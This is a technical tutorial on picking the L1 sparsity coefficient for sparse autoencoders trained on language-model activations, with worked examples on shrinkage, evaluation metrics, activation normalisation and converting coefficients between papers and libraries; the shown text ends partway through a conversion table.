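# Choosing the L1 coefficient of a sparse autoencoder

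## The training loss and the quantities being traded

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that approximates the internal state of a larger one, usually a language model, as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how neural networks compute their outputs, use SAEs to break that state into parts a person can understand. In the standard version, the L1 coefficient is a number chosen before training that controls how much accuracy the SAE gives up to use fewer directions.

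### Activations and superposition

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each of its layers turns every token into a list of numbers. That list is the layer's activation for the token, a point in a space with one dimension per entry. Trying to interpret an activation one entry, or neuron, at a time mostly fails. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer model with 512 neurons and found one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

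The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more concepts, or "features", than it has dimensions and gives each one its own direction. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but for many more that are nearly perpendicular. The features' directions therefore overlap and interfere with each other. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* that this arrangement is worthwhile only if few features are present at once.

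Researchers look for more directions than dimensions. Recovering a long list of feature strengths from a shorter list of neuron values has infinitely many solutions, but assuming that most of the strengths are zero makes the problem solvable. When this works, a direction can match a single feature much more closely than a neuron does. Bricken and colleagues found a direction for Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of their training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which that direction is active. No single neuron in the model responded to Arabic script as specifically.

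### The autoencoder and its loss

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, write the standard ReLU SAE as two equations, an encoder and a decoder:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{enc}(x - b_{dec}) + b_{enc}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

The encoder takes an activation *x*, subtracts a bias, and computes one weighted sum for each hidden unit. It then adds a separate bias to each sum and applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder multiplies each unit's output by that unit's direction (a column of $W_{dec}$), adds up these products, and adds back the bias that the encoder subtracted. The result is the reconstruction, $\hat{x}$.

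A *latent* is a hidden unit together with its encoder weights and decoder direction. Many papers also call latents "features", which confuses what the SAE learned with the concept it may or may not have captured. The *dictionary width* is the number of latents. Bricken and colleagues tried widths from 512 to 131,072 on the same 512 neurons.

Training adjusts the weights and biases to make this loss small, on average over many tokens:

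$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 coefficient λ times the sum of the latent activations, which equals their L1 norm because ReLU outputs are never negative. Cunningham and colleagues use the same loss with α in place of λ and force the encoder and decoder matrices to be transposes of each other.

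An SAE could halve the L1 penalty by halving every latent activation and doubling the length of every decoder direction, without changing the reconstruction or which latents fire. Repeating this would shrink the penalty toward zero. Bricken and colleagues prevent this by fixing the length of every decoder direction at 1. A later method in Anthropic's research notes, *Circuits Updates* (2024), lets the lengths vary but multiplies each activation in the penalty by the length of its decoder direction, so this rescaling no longer lowers the penalty.

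Researchers want to keep L0, the number of latents that fire on a token, small. L0 changes in whole steps, so it has no useful gradient, and training penalises the L1 sum of the activations instead. Researchers still report L0 because it is the number of latents someone would have to read to understand one token, whereas the L1 sum also depends on how large the activations are. The best-known side effect of penalising L1 is shrinkage, a systematic underestimate of latent activations.

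### Three tokens and four latents

In a made-up example small enough to work through by hand, activations have two entries, and three tokens have activations (3, 0), (0, 3) and (3, 3). The SAE has four latents with decoder directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.8) and (−1, 0), all of length 1. The encoder uses the same four vectors as weights, with biases −1, −1, −3.4 and −1. The decoder bias is zero.

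For the third latent on the third token, the weighted sum is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.2, and the bias brings it down to 0.8. On the first token the same latent gets 1.8 − 3.4 = −1.6, which ReLU turns into zero. The rest goes the same way:

| Token | Activation | Latent activations | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 0) | 2, 0, 0, 0 | (2, 0) | 1 |
| 2 | (0, 3) | 0, 2, 0, 0 | (0, 2) | 1 |
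| 3 | (3, 3) | 2, 2, 0.8, 0 | (2.48, 2.64) | 0.4 |

The latent activations sum to 2, 2 and 4.8, an average of 2.93. With λ = 0.3 the average loss is 0.8 + 0.3 × 2.93 = 1.68.

**L0** is the average number of latents with non-zero activation per token, $\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x)\|_0$. Here it is (1 + 1 + 3) / 3 = 1.67. This average doesn't show that three latents were active on the third token and only one on each of the others. Some code counts only activations above a tiny threshold, as in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

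**MSE**, the mean squared error, is $\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2$, which here is (1 + 1 + 0.4) / 3 = 0.8. Bricken and colleagues also average over the entries of the vector, which would make it 0.4.

A raw MSE means little by itself, since doubling every activation and its reconstruction would quadruple it. **Normalised MSE** divides it by the error of some stated baseline. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use the baseline of always predicting the mean activation $\bar{x}$:

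$$\text{normalised MSE} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \bar{x}\|_2^2}$$

The mean of the three tokens is (2, 2), and their squared distances from it are 5, 5 and 2. The baseline error is the average of these distances, 4, so the normalised MSE is 0.8 / 4 = 0.2. **Explained variance** is one minus this ratio, or 0.8.

That is the definition in most papers, but *Feature Starvation* uses a different one under the same name:

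$$1 - \frac{\sum_j \mathrm{Var}(x_j - \hat{x}_j)}{\sum_j \mathrm{Var}(x_j)}$$

The variance in the numerator leaves out the average error, so an error that is the same on every token doesn't lower explained variance. In the made-up case, several entries of the reconstructions are too small and none are too large. Removing the average error cuts the numerator from 0.8 to 0.34, which raises explained variance from 0.80 to 0.92 for the same SAE and tokens.

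All of these measures weight errors equally in every direction, but even a small error could fall on something the later layers depend on. **Spliced loss** tests for this by measuring how well the language model predicts the next token when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation at the chosen layer.

$$H_{SAE} = \mathbb{E}\,[-\log p(\text{next token} \mid x \text{ replaced by } \hat{x})]$$

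Suppose the unmodified model has losses of 2, 3 and 4 on the three tokens, averaging 3.0. If splicing in the reconstructions raises them to 2.3, 3.2 and 4.4, the spliced loss is 3.3.

**Loss recovered** puts this on a scale from the unmodified model (1) to the model with the activation ablated, usually by setting it to zero (0):

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H_{ablated} - H_{SAE}}{H_{ablated} - H_{original}}$$

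If zeroing the activation gives losses of 7, 8 and 9, averaging 8, the fraction of loss the SAE recovers is (8 − 3.3) / (8 − 3) = 0.94. Scores tend to look high because zeroing a layer raises the loss a lot.

Reported values vary widely. Bricken and colleagues recovered 79% of the loss in the 4,096-latent run they studied most, and 94.5% in a run with 131,072 latents and an L1 coefficient of 0.004. In Anthropic's 2024 notes, an SAE with 131,072 latents on a one-layer model had an L0 of 99.6, a normalised MSE of 0.031 and a loss recovered of 0.983 at λ = 2. Raising λ to 10 cut the number of active latents by about 80%, to 20.1, roughly quadrupled the error, to 0.131, and lowered the loss recovered to 0.914.

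The fourth latent in the made-up case never fires, but three tokens are far too few to call it dead. A **dead latent** is one that stays silent over a stated large number of tokens, which varies between papers. Gao and colleagues (2024) use 10 million. Bricken and colleagues (2023) used 12,500 training steps of 8,192 activations each, or about 100 million, so a latent that fires once in 50 million tokens will usually be dead by the 2024 definition and alive by the 2023 one. Dead latents count towards the dictionary width but contribute nothing to the reconstruction. Without countermeasures, Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die.

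### What neither axis measures

Training the same SAE at several values of λ produces a set of candidates, from which one must be chosen. As λ increases, fewer latents are active on each input and the reconstruction gets worse.

We can't choose λ by comparing training losses, because λ is part of the loss. The made-up SAE above has a loss of 1.68 at λ = 0.3 and 1.09 at λ = 0.1 with the same weights, and picking the coefficient with the lowest loss would mean picking zero. Anthropic also states in its notes that losses at different L1 coefficients are not comparable.

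L0 and reconstruction error are at least comparable in principle, but neither measures whether a latent means anything. Gao and colleagues describe an extreme case, an SAE of unlimited width that assigns a separate latent to every possible activation. It would have an L0 of 1 and an error of zero, the best possible score on both, without capturing any structure in the activations.

Nobody trains an SAE like that, so it matters whether the problem also occurs at ordinary sizes. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on synthetic data whose true directions they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, made each sample from about 20 of them, and trained four kinds of SAE with 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20. In the more realistic of their two settings, where some directions are far more common than others,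 all four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest latents for each input, recovered 43%.

The experiment shows that SAEs with the same target sparsity and about the same explained variance can differ several-fold in how much they get right. It doesn't show that SAEs with very good reconstruction miss most features, because 71% explained variance is modest next to the figures from Anthropic's one-layer model, and none of the four SAEs was a ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty.

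*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) offers a reason to expect this. If two features often occur together, a single latent pointing between them can represent both while using only one active latent, so an SAE trained to be sparse and accurate benefits from mixing them. The paper proves that requiring purer latents can never improve the best achievable sparsity at a given error, or the best error at a given sparsity. In its toy model, the requirement usually makes one of the two worse.

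Their measure of mixing is 1 minus each latent's squared cosine similarity with its closest true feature, averaged over latents. If the true features in the made-up case lay along the two axes, the third latent would score 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, the other three would score zero, and the average would be 0.09. The calculation requires the true directions, which nobody has for a real language model. Mencattini and colleagues also checked the substitutes that people use on real models, and no widely used one clearly met their criteria.

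In 2023, Bricken and colleagues looked for a single satisfactory metric for SAEs, comparable to test loss in most of machine learning, and reported that they had found none. They first tried an information-theoretic metric, under which the best decomposition minimises the total information in the autoencoder and the data. This metric did not generally track sparsity or how interpretable the latents seemed. Runs with an L0 in the hundreds and low reconstruction error could score better than much sparser runs.

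*Towards Monosemanticity* combined four signals to judge its autoencoders: manual inspection of latents, how many latents were live and how often they fired, reconstruction error, and toy models with known answers. Only manual inspection looks directly at what latents mean in a real model, and it was not fully reliable either, since some latents that first looked like nonsense made sense on closer inspection.

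According to Anthropic's notes, the team still lacked a gold-standard way to judge an SAE in April 2024, and it used the training loss as a proxy when comparing runs at a fixed coefficient. It chose the coefficient values that gave the most useful latents for the analyses it wanted to do next.

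## How the coefficient decides which latents fire

The effect of λ is easiest to work out for one latent on one token. Suppose the token's activation points exactly along the latent's decoder direction and has length *a*, and the decoder bias is zero. Decoder directions have length 1, so a latent activation of *f* gives a reconstruction of length *f*, and the loss is

$$(a - f)^2 + \lambda f, \qquad f \ge 0$$

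The slope of this loss with respect to *f* is −2(*a* − *f*) + λ, which is zero at *f* = *a* − λ/2. If *a* is below λ/2, that value is negative and ReLU rules it out. The loss then rises from *f* = 0 onwards, so the best choice is zero. Together the two cases give

$$f = \max\left(0,\; a - \frac{\lambda}{2}\right)$$

So the latent fires only when *a* exceeds λ/2, and when it does fire, its activation is λ/2 less than *a*.

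Rajamanoharan and colleagues illustrate this with λ = 1 and *a* = 1, where the best activation is 1/2. The loss there is 0.75, with 0.25 from error and 0.5 from the penalty. Perfect reconstruction gives a loss of 1, all from the penalty, and an activation of zero also gives 1, all from error. When *a* = 0.4, which is below the threshold of 0.5, an activation of zero gives the lowest loss, 0.16. An activation of 0.1 gives 0.19, and perfect reconstruction gives 0.4.

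The amount lost is the same at every strength. At λ = 1, a latent that should be at 10 ends up at 9.5, a loss of 5%, while one that should be at 1 loses half. How often a feature occurs makes no difference in this simple case. Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, do the calculation for a feature that is present with probability *p*, and *p* cancels because it multiplies both the error and the penalty.

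### Overlapping directions and imperfect encoders

A real dictionary has many latents, and their directions overlap. Hold all latents but one fixed, and let $r_i$ be the part of the activation that the others leave unreconstructed. The same calculation then gives

$$f_i = \max\left(0,\; d_i \cdot r_i - \frac{\lambda}{2}\right), \qquad r_i = x - b_{dec} - \sum_{j \ne i} f_j d_j$$

where $d_i$ is the latent's decoder direction. A latent can point strongly along the activation and still stay silent, because other latents have already covered its part.

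The four-latent SAE from the made-up example shows this. Its third token is (3, 3), and λ = 2 gives a threshold of 1. With the decoder held fixed, the best latent activations are 0.125, 0, 3.125 and 0. The second latent has direction (0, 1), and its dot product with the token's activation is 3, well above the threshold. It still doesn't fire, because the first and third latents leave only (1, 0.5) unreconstructed, and its dot product with that remainder is 0.5, which is below the threshold.

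The SAE's encoder produced activations of 2, 2, 0.8 and 0 on this token. At λ = 2, their loss is 10, compared with 7.75 for the best activations. The encoder uses three latents, but two would give a lower loss. On the other two tokens, where one latent is enough, the encoder's output is optimal.

An SAE computes its latent activations in one pass instead of searching for the best ones on each token. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) calls this amortised inference, and the resulting shortfall the amortisation gap. The gap is zero only if the encoder is flexible enough and trained well enough to find an optimal code for every activation. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proves that a standard encoder, a linear map followed by a nonlinearity, can't recover every sparse code from a lower-dimensional projection.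 This is true even where compressed sensing theory guarantees that a better method could.

A better encoder might not improve interpretability. Rajamanoharan and colleagues consider the question open, but they repeat an argument from Bricken and colleagues that a language model is unlikely to use features that only an iterative search can find in its activations. If that is right, a simple encoder would be a useful restriction.

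Overlap also makes the threshold a compromise. In a toy case from the same paper, a feature is present on half of the tokens. When it is absent, interference from other features makes the projection onto the encoder direction vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. When it is present, the projection varies around 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5. A latent with its threshold at 0 measures the feature well, but it also fires on half of the tokens without the feature. Raising the threshold to 1 cuts this to about 16% of those tokens, but a ReLU latent then outputs the projection minus 1. Doubling the output corrects the average but distorts individual values, turning a projection of 1.5 into 1 and one of 2.5 into 3. L1 does little to discourage the weak false firings, since they add little to the penalty. According to the paper, nobody has tested this toy model empirically.

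The discussion so far treats the decoder directions as fixed, but training changes them too. Merging two features that occur together into one latent lowers the L1 sum as well as L0. For two perpendicular features at strength 1, the sum falls from 2 to √2, or about 1.41. A larger λ gives this reduction more weight in the loss. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* uses features with known co-occurrence and finds latents that don't fire, or fire only weakly, on some tokens where their feature is present. When the features co-occur only some of the time, whether this happens depends on the strength of the sparsity penalty. A latent's failure to fire is therefore weak evidence that its feature is absent.

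### λ as an exchange rate

With many latents and a learned decoder there is no simple formula for the best SAE, but a short argument still constrains how the best SAEs at different coefficients relate to each other. Let $D_1$ and $S_1$ be the MSE and the average L1 sum of the SAE with the lowest possible loss at λ₁, and let $D_2$ and $S_2$ be the same quantities at a larger coefficient λ₂. Each SAE is at least as good as the other at its own coefficient:

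$$D_1 + \lambda_1 S_1 \le D_2 + \lambda_1 S_2, \qquad D_2 + \lambda_2 S_2 \le D_1 + \lambda_2 S_1$$

Rearranging both gives

$$\lambda_1 (S_1 - S_2) \;\le\; D_2 - D_1 \;\le\; \lambda_2 (S_1 - S_2)$$

Since λ₂ is larger than λ₁, the outer two terms can be in this order only if $S_1 - S_2$ is not negative. So raising λ can't raise the L1 sum, and it can't lower the MSE. If the L1 sum does fall, dividing by the fall gives

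$$\lambda_1 \;\le\; \frac{D_2 - D_1}{S_1 - S_2} \;\le\; \lambda_2$$

The middle term is the rise in MSE per unit reduction in L1, so λ sets how much MSE can rise for each unit reduction. At λ = 0.5, training should reduce the L1 sum by 1 only if this adds at most 0.5 to the squared error.

The one-latent case with *a* = 1 is a quick check. Raising λ from 0.4 to 0.8 lowers the latent activation from 0.8 to 0.6 and raises the squared error from 0.04 to 0.16. The error rises by 0.12 and L1 falls by 0.2, a ratio of 0.6.

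This argument doesn't need the loss to be convex or even differentiable. *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources* (Everett, 1963) showed that multipliers work for arbitrary functions on any set. *Finding Everett's Lagrange Multipliers by Linear Programming* (Brooks and Geoffrion, 1966) restates the problem as maximising an objective minus a sum of other functions, each multiplied by a non-negative multiplier. For an SAE, the objective is the negative of the MSE, the only other function is the L1 sum, and the multiplier is λ.

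Everett calls the method "fail-safe" because any solution it finds is a true solution. For SAEs, this means that the SAE with the lowest loss at a given λ also has the lowest MSE of all SAEs with the same L1 sum or less. If another SAE had a lower MSE without a higher L1 sum, its loss would be lower too.

The reverse doesn't hold, and some good SAEs may not be optimal at any λ. Suppose only three SAEs are possible, with L1 sums of 4, 3 and 2 and MSEs of 1, 2.9 and 3. The second has the lowest MSE of those with an L1 sum of 3 or less. But the first has the lowest loss when λ is below 1, and the third does when λ is above 1. At λ = 1 those two tie at 5 while the second has a loss of 5.9, so a sweep over λ would never find the second.

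The argument requires both SAEs to be global optima, chosen from the same set of possible SAEs on the same data, with MSE and L1 measured exactly as in the training loss. Gradient descent doesn't guarantee a global optimum. If two published runs meet the other conditions but violate the inequality, at least one of them is not a global optimum for its coefficient.

### Why L0 can rise with λ

The inequality does not include L0, the number of latents that fire. Ten latents with activation 0.2 and one with activation 2 have the same L1 sum, so a limit on L1 only weakly constrains L0.

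It is even possible for a higher λ to make more latents fire at the exact optimum. Take a dictionary with three directions, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (2/3, 2/3, 1/3), all of length 1, and a token with activation (3, 3, −1). Keeping the directions fixed, the best latent activations are:

| λ | Latent activations | L0 | L1 sum | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5, 2.5, 0 | 2 | 5 | 1.5 |
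| 3 | 0.5, 0.5, 1.5 | 3 | 2.5 | 6.75 |

The third latent covers both of the first two entries, which lowers L1, but it pushes the third entry the wrong way. At λ = 1 the reduction in L1 doesn't make up for the extra error, so the third latent stays off. At λ = 3 it does, and all three latents fire because the first two are still needed at a low level. As required, raising λ from 1 to 3 lowers L1 (by 2.5) and raises squared error (by 5.25), and the ratio of these changes, 5.25 / 2.5 = 2.1, lies between 1 and 3.

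In a real training run, the directions would also move. In most sweeps with thousands of latents, L0 does fall as λ rises, but there are exceptions. On one layer of Gemma-7B, a language model from Google, Rajamanoharan and colleagues got an L0 of 39.1 at λ = 0.00003 and 46.4 at λ = 0.00004, though far more latents were dead in the first run.

### What shrinkage does to the curve

If the active latents have perpendicular directions, each one's activation is too low by λ/2, which adds λ²/4 to the squared error. An SAE with an L0 of 50 would have an MSE of at least 12.5λ², even if the right latents fired on every token. Shrinkage therefore worsens reconstruction at every point of the sweep. Doubling λ quadruples the error per active latent, although the total may grow by less because fewer latents are active.

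To measure shrinkage in trained SAEs, Rajamanoharan and colleagues compute γ, the number that minimises the squared error when all reconstructions are divided by it. γ is 1 when there is no bias and 0.5 in the example with λ = 1 and *a* = 1. In ten runs on the output of an attention layer of Gemma-7B, they raised λ from 0.00001 to 0.00009. L0 fell from 329.7 to 10.8, and γ fell almost steadily from 0.895 to 0.715. By the definition of γ, dividing by it removes error equal to (1 − γ)² times the mean squared length of the corrected reconstructions. This is about 1% of that mean squared length at the lowest λ and 8% at the highest.

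The pattern is less consistent elsewhere. One run on the residual stream, the running total that every layer of the model reads and adds to, had a γ of 2.18, so its reconstructions were far too large, and more than 90% of its latents were dead.

Wright and Sharkey found signs of shrinkage in Pythia-70m, a much smaller model. In every layer but the last, the reconstructions averaged less than 90% of the length of the original activations. This is weak evidence on its own, because an unbiased reconstruction that misses part of the activation is also shorter than the original. For example, a reconstruction that misses 20% of the squared length has about 89% of the original length, even without shrinkage.

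Their fine-tuning experiment is more convincing. They trained the SAEs further without the L1 penalty, keeping the encoder frozen so that the same latents fired on the same tokens. Training a scale factor for each latent cut the MSE by 6%, and training the decoder as well cut it by about 9%. When they unfroze the encoder, many more latents fired because no penalty held the threshold in place.

The scale factors also test the one-latent formula. The formula predicts that every latent loses the same amount, so weak latents should need larger factors. They did, with a correlation of −0.71 between a latent's factor and the logarithm of its strength. The formula also implies that frequency shouldn't matter, but latents that fired more often needed larger factors, with a correlation of 0.79, which fell only to 0.65 after controlling for strength. So the formula is about right for strength but doesn't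 fully account for the effect of frequency, possibly because it ignores how latents interact.

Correcting the activations after training recovers only part of the reconstruction accuracy lost to the L1 penalty. Gao and colleagues kept the set of active latents fixed on each token and re-optimised their values. In ReLU SAEs, this raised the values on average and reduced the error, but TopK SAEs still performed better. Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared ReLU SAEs with their Gated SAEs, which determine whether a latent fires separately from how strongly it fires, and apply the L1 penalty only to whether it fires. Adding a learned rescaling and shift to a frozen ReLU SAE closed only a small part of the gap. They conclude that most of the Gated SAE's advantage comes from better encoder and decoder directions.

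A high λ may also produce worse directions. Rajamanoharan and colleagues discarded the encoders of trained SAEs and used a stronger search algorithm to pick latents from each decoder. When the search could use at most 10 latents, decoders from ReLU SAEs trained at an L0 of about 100 did better than those trained at about 10. The search applied no L1 penalty, so shrunken activations can't explain the difference. One possible explanation is that L0 overstates how many latents the SAEs trained at about 100 relied on, since ReLU SAEs tend to have many very weak activations.

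Gao and colleagues trained a ReLU SAE with a low λ, kept its encoder unchanged, and zeroed all latent activations below a fixed cutoff. This sometimes gave better reconstruction than training with a higher λ to reach a similar L0. The cutoff removes weak activations without shrinking strong ones, whereas raising λ also shrinks the strong ones.

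## Activation scale and loss conventions

Published L1 coefficients run from 0.00001 for SAEs on Gemma-7B to 10 for SAEs on Anthropic's small models. These values can't be compared directly as measures of penalty strength, because a coefficient's effect also depends on how large the activations are and on whether the loss sums or averages its terms, and both differ between papers.

### The scaling rule

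Multiply every activation at a layer by a positive number *c*. An SAE can follow this change exactly by keeping its weights and multiplying its biases by *c*. Every latent activation and every reconstruction then comes out *c* times as large, and the same latents fire as before. The squared error *D* grows by a factor of *c*², but the L1 sum *S* grows only by a factor of *c*. With a new coefficient λ′, the loss is

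$$c^2 D + \lambda' c\, S = c^2\left(D + \frac{\lambda'}{c}\, S\right)$$

The factor *c*² doesn't affect which SAE has the lowest loss, and the part in brackets equals the original loss when λ′ = *c*λ. So activations *c* times as large need a coefficient *c* times as large to give the same solution.

Suppose a token has three features with perpendicular directions. At an early layer their strengths are 3, 1 and 0.4, and at a later layer each is four times as strong. With one latent per feature, each latent activation is the strength minus λ/2, or zero if that is negative:

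| Layer | λ | Latent activations | L0 | Squared error | Error as share of squared length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1 | 2.5, 0.5, 0 | 2 | 0.66 | 6.5% |
| Later | 1 | 11.5, 3.5, 1.1 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.5% |
| Later | 4 | 10, 2, 0 | 2 | 10.56 | 6.5% |
| Early | 4 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 5.16 | 51% |

At λ = 1, the later layer has one more active latent than the early layer and less than a tenth of its relative error. The layers differ only in scale, but someone comparing them might conclude that the later one contains more features or is easier to reconstruct. With λ = 4, the later layer has the same L0 and relative error as the early layer at λ = 1. Using λ = 4 at the early layer leaves only one latent active and loses half of the squared length.

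The rule describes the best SAE, but training may not reach it equally well at every scale. Anthropic, for example, limits the length of the gradient to 1 during training. Scaling up the activations and λ by *c* multiplies the gradients of the weights by *c*², so the limit would apply more often. Rescaling the activations to a standard size and leaving λ alone avoids this.

The exponent also depends on the penalty. Some newer SAEs penalise L0 directly. Scaling the activations by *c* multiplies the squared error by *c*² but doesn't change L0, so the L0 coefficient has to be multiplied by *c*² to keep the same balance between the two terms.

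### Three normalisation schemes

In its April 2024 notes, Anthropic multiplies the whole dataset of activations by one constant so that their average L2 norm is √*n*, where *n* is the number of entries in each activation vector. This is meant to give λ the same meaning for transformers of different sizes. Anthropic suggests λ = 5 as the default.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used λ = 5 for three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's production models. They note that this number only has meaning given how they normalise activations. They refer to the April notes for details but describe a slightly different constant, which makes the average *squared* length equal to *n*. If *v* is the standard deviation of the lengths divided by their mean, the two averages are related by

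$$\mathbb{E}\,\|x\|^2 = (1 + v^2)\,\big(\mathbb{E}\,\|x\|\big)^2$$

The second scheme therefore makes activations smaller by a factor of √(1 + *v*²), and λ = 5 is stronger by the same factor. If lengths typically vary by 20% around their mean, the difference is only 2%. It becomes large when a few tokens have much longer activations than the rest.

Gao and colleagues normalise each token's activation separately, subtracting the mean of its entries and dividing by the length of the result, so every activation has length 1. This makes activations smaller than in Anthropic's scheme by a factor of about √*n*, and λ should shrink by the same factor. For GPT-2 small, whose activations have 768 entries, λ = 5 becomes about 0.18. The conversion is only approximate because the scheme rescales each token by a different amount, which no single constant can reproduce.

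Per-token normalisation also changes what the SAE learns. Gao and colleagues measure reconstruction error after normalising, so a 10% error counts the same on every token, however long the original activation was. But the SAE's input no longer contains the original length, so the SAE can't represent anything the model encodes in it. Splicing a reconstruction back into the model requires restoring the length and average that normalisation removed.

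### What √*n* keeps constant

In an *n*-dimensional space, the squared projections of an activation onto *n* perpendicular directions add up to its squared length. If the activation has length √*n*, these squared projections average 1, and the expected squared projection onto a random direction is also 1. So for any *n*, its projection onto an unrelated direction typically has a magnitude of about 1 and can be positive or negative.

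In the one-latent case, λ = 5 puts the threshold at 2.5, which is two and a half times this typical projection. Projections of a high-dimensional vector onto random directions are nearly normally distributed, so an unrelated direction would exceed the threshold about 0.6% of the time. In a dictionary of 131,072 random directions, about 800 latents would fire per token. Far fewer fire in practice, because trained directions aren't random and each latent that fires leaves less for the others to reconstruct. At the three sites where Anthropic reports results for λ = 5, L0 was between 33 and 70.

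The √*n* scheme keeps the threshold constant relative to this kind of interference, but not relative to the features. A feature that always accounts for 0.3 of an activation's length has a strength of 0.3 × √512 = 6.8 in a model with 512-entry activations, so at λ = 5 shrinkage removes 37% of it. With 8,192 entries the strength is 27.2 and shrinkage removes 9%. For features like this, setting the length to 1 would keep the relative loss the same at both sizes. Which scheme makes λ more portable depends on whether features in larger models take up a smaller share of the activation, which can't be determined from the scaling argument alone.

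Anthropic's two schemes also measure length without first subtracting the average activation. Suppose a vector shared by all tokens accounts for half of the average squared length. The decoder bias can reconstruct this vector without adding to the L1 penalty, so the latents only have to reconstruct the remainder, whose typical projection is 0.71 instead of 1. The threshold of 2.5 is then 3.5 times the typical projection. Two layers with the same normalised length can therefore have different effective penalties if one has a larger shared component.

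### Tokens that stay too large

Multiplying all token activation vectors by the same constant leaves their relative lengths unchanged. Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained SAEs on one layer of Gemma-2-2b and found that activations at the start of a sequence are far larger than usual. It excluded those positions from training and used them to test whether SAEs trained at lower numerical precision still worked on extreme inputs.

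A single token with a very large activation can make the overall error look low even when the SAE reconstructs almost every other token poorly. In a made-up sequence of 128 tokens, the first activation has length 20 and the other 127 have length 1. The first token's squared length is 400, about three times the others' combined total of 127. If the SAE misses 1% of the first token's squared length and 40% of the others', the total error is 4 + 50.8 out of 527, or about 10%.

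The L1 penalty also affects tokens unevenly because its threshold is the same for every token. Relative to the activation's norm, the threshold is 20 times lower on the first token than on the others.

The difference between Anthropic's two constants also becomes large here. Setting the average length to √*n* gives the ordinary tokens a length of 0.87√*n*, while setting the average squared length to *n* gives them a length of 0.49√*n*. For those tokens, λ = 5 is about 1.8 times as strong under the second scheme. Leaving the long tokens out of training makes the two schemes agree again, but the resulting SAE may not work on those tokens.

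### Sums and averages

The loss in the equations so far adds up the squared error over all entries and the activations over all latents. Code often averages one or both instead. Write α for the coefficient as it appears in the code, *n* for the number of entries and *J* for the dictionary width. Multiplying the whole loss by a constant doesn't change the best SAE, so each version has an equivalent λ in the summed loss:

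| Squared error | L1 term | Equivalent λ |
|---|---|---|
| Sum over entries | Sum over latents | α |
| Average over entries | Sum over latents | α*n* |
| Average over entries | Average over latents | α*n*/*J* |
| Sum over entries | Average over latents | α/*J* |
| Half the sum | Sum over latents | 2α |

For the third row, the loss is the squared error divided by *n*, plus α times the L1 sum divided by *J*. Multiplying this loss by *n* gives the squared error plus α*n*/*J* times the L1 sum. With *n* = 256 entries, *J* = 512 latents and α = 0.1, the equivalent λ is 0.05.

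Averaging the L1 penalty over latents makes the effect of a given α depend on dictionary width. If the width *J* rises from 512 to 4,096 and α stays at 0.1, λ falls from 0.05 to 0.006. In a sweep over α and width, the best α would therefore rise with width even if the best λ were the same at every width. A trend in the best α is evidence of an effect of width itself only if it remains after α is converted to λ.

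Averaging over entries may also explain part of the increase in Anthropic's coefficients from 2023 to 2024. Bricken and colleagues used values such as 0.004 in 2023 and reported MSE as an average over the 512 entries. If their training loss also averaged over entries, 0.004 is equivalent to 0.004 × 512, or about 2, in the summed loss. That is within the range of 2 to 10 that Anthropic tried in 2024, though the activations may have had a different scale.

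### Converting published coefficients

A full conversion takes two steps. First, find the equivalent λ in the summed loss. Then adjust for scale: if the activations the SAE receives have an average length of *m*, the coefficient in Anthropic's April 2024 units is

$$\lambda_{\text{std}} = \lambda \cdot \frac{\sqrt{n}}{m}$$

*Training Sparse Autoencoders*, from the documentation of the widely used open-source library SAELens, now labels L1 SAEs a legacy architecture but still explains how to train them. Its main example uses a coefficient of 5 and a normalisation setting called "expected_average_only_in". An older version of the code implements this setting by multiplying activations by √*n* divided by their average length, which it estimates from 1,000 batches by default. Both the normalisation and the coefficient match Anthropic's April 2024 scheme, so the SAELens loss probably sums the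 squared error too.

A shorter example for standard SAEs in the same documentation also sets the coefficient to 5 but leaves out the normalisation setting. Anyone who copies it should check that normalisation is on. Without normalisation, a coefficient of 5 is far too strong for a layer whose activations have an average length of 1, and very weak for one where the average length is several thousand.

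AI Safety Foundation's *Sparse Autoencoder loss* documents another library, whose default coefficient is 0.001. The library's code sums the latent activations and adds a squared-error term named "mse". The name suggests that the error is averaged over entries, which would make the default equivalent to λ = 0.77 for activations with 768 entries. If the error is summed instead, λ is 0.001. Hu used this library for the baseline SAEs in *Normalizing Sparse Autoencoders*, a post about inconsistent sparsity across the layers of GPT-2.

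| Source | Length of activations | Squared error | Coefficient | λ in April 2024 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Average √*n* | Summed | 5 | 5 |
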